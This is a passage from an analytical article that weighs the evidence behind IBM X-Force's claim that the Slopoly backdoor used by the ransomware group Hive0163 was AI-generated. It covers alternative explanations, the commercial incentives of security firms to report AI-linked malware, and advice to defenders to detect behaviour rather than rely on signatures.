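The calculation assumes that either an AI or a human wrote each script, but a script can be the work of both. A Hive0163 developer might have written a working backdoor and then asked a model to tidy it up. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' finding that skilled criminals used AI to help with ordinary programming tasks.

The same evidence supports "AI was involved" better than it supports "AI-generated". Suppose, again for illustration, that out of 1,000 scripts, models wrote 200, people wrote 100 that models then tidied up, and people wrote the other 700 unaided. If the traits appear in 60% of the first two groups and 5% of the third, 215 scripts will have them, as before. A model was involved in 180 of these (84%) but wrote only 120 (56%).

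A model might also have written the code for someone other than Hive0163. Criminals constantly reuse one another's scripts, and Hughes and colleagues saw sellers advertise simple products as made with AI. MalwareTech lists hired developers among the services criminals can buy. Hive0163 could have copied parts of Slopoly from published code, or paid a contractor who used a model without mentioning it. The label "AI-generated" would then be accurate, but it would not follow that a major ransomware group had adopted AI, as X-Force claimed. X-Force had not seen the framework before, which counts against wholesale copying but not against a contractor or a few borrowed sections.

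The least plausible of the three explanations is that the attackers planted the style on purpose. IBM notes that analysts use malware to attribute attacks and to estimate how capable a group is, so a group might want a backdoor to look like a beginner's work with a chatbot. This would be easy, since a model will add tutorial-style comments to any script on request. But the other malware in the same attack was enough to identify Hive0163, so disguising one script would have gained the group very little.

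### Do security companies gain from finding AI?

MalwareTech accuses security companies of rushing to publish on "anything remotely AI-shaped", which leaves even experts with an unrealistic idea of how common AI-powered attacks are. One of its examples is PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from the university. PromptLock did use an LLM, so ESET was wrong only about who had made it and why. X-Force could not have made the same mistake about Slopoly, because it found the malware in a real attack.

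*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) made a far less careful claim, stating in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven. Two of the four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. TechRadar reports that MIT Sloan published the paper, then took it down after Hutchins and another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, ridiculed it. Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing ransomware groups as using AI.

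IBM also has a commercial interest. In its Slopoly report, it warns that AI will force defenders to "fundamentally rethink" security, and it ends by offering a free trial of X-Force's threat intelligence and a briefing with its specialists.

X-Force calls Slopoly "mediocre at best" and "relatively unspectacular", doubts that AI will make malware noticeably more sophisticated yet, and criticises earlier "doom and gloom" about AI malware. It was therefore probably not just trying to frighten customers.

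Calling the code mediocre is a good answer to the charge that X-Force exaggerated the script's danger, but a weaker one to the charge that it was too quick to see AI. X-Force treats the gap between Slopoly's title and its abilities as a sign of AI, so the code's mediocrity helps its case. A mediocre script also suits the report's warning about the future, because readers can imagine what the same group might do with a better model.

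Commercial interest probably affects which findings companies publish more than how their analysts read a script. A new backdoor that may be AI-written makes a good report, while an equally simple one that looks human-written may not get a report. Even if every published judgement were honest and careful, readers who saw only the published cases would overestimate how much malware is AI-written. Analysts who learn what AI-written malware looks like from one another's reports could make the same mistake.

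### What defenders need to know

X-Force advises defenders to focus on detecting behaviour instead of relying on signatures, which match known files. Security software can look for Slopoly's scheduled task and its regular signals to a server, whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

Unit 42 makes the same argument about AI-enabled malware in general, that AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs. It adds that its parent company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The argument does not depend on this evidence, which is limited because few of the samples tried to reach a customer and the company sells the products.

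SC Media's report on the Huntress case gives another reason to watch behaviour: a signature is no use against a script written for a single attack. AI makes such scripts easier to produce, but a human-written builder that changes each copy causes the same problem. X-Force's advice would therefore be just as sound if a person had written every line of Slopoly.

Speed of response also matters more to a victim than whether AI wrote the malware. According to figures MalwareTech cites from the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more privileged account. That average had been falling since before ChatGPT came out. Hive0163 kept its access through Slopoly for more than a week, and knowing that a model had written the script would not have helped the victim find it sooner.

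The answer matters more to people who track the group over time. If Hive0163 can have a replacement written in an afternoon, exposing one backdoor will do it little harm, and defenders should expect unfamiliar tools in its next attacks. A "likely" judgment is enough reason for them to prepare, because little is lost if it turns out to be wrong. Anyone using Slopoly to measure how many attacks involve AI needs more certainty, or at least a way to record the doubt. The OECD's entry has a category for incidents but no field for the probability that AI was involved.
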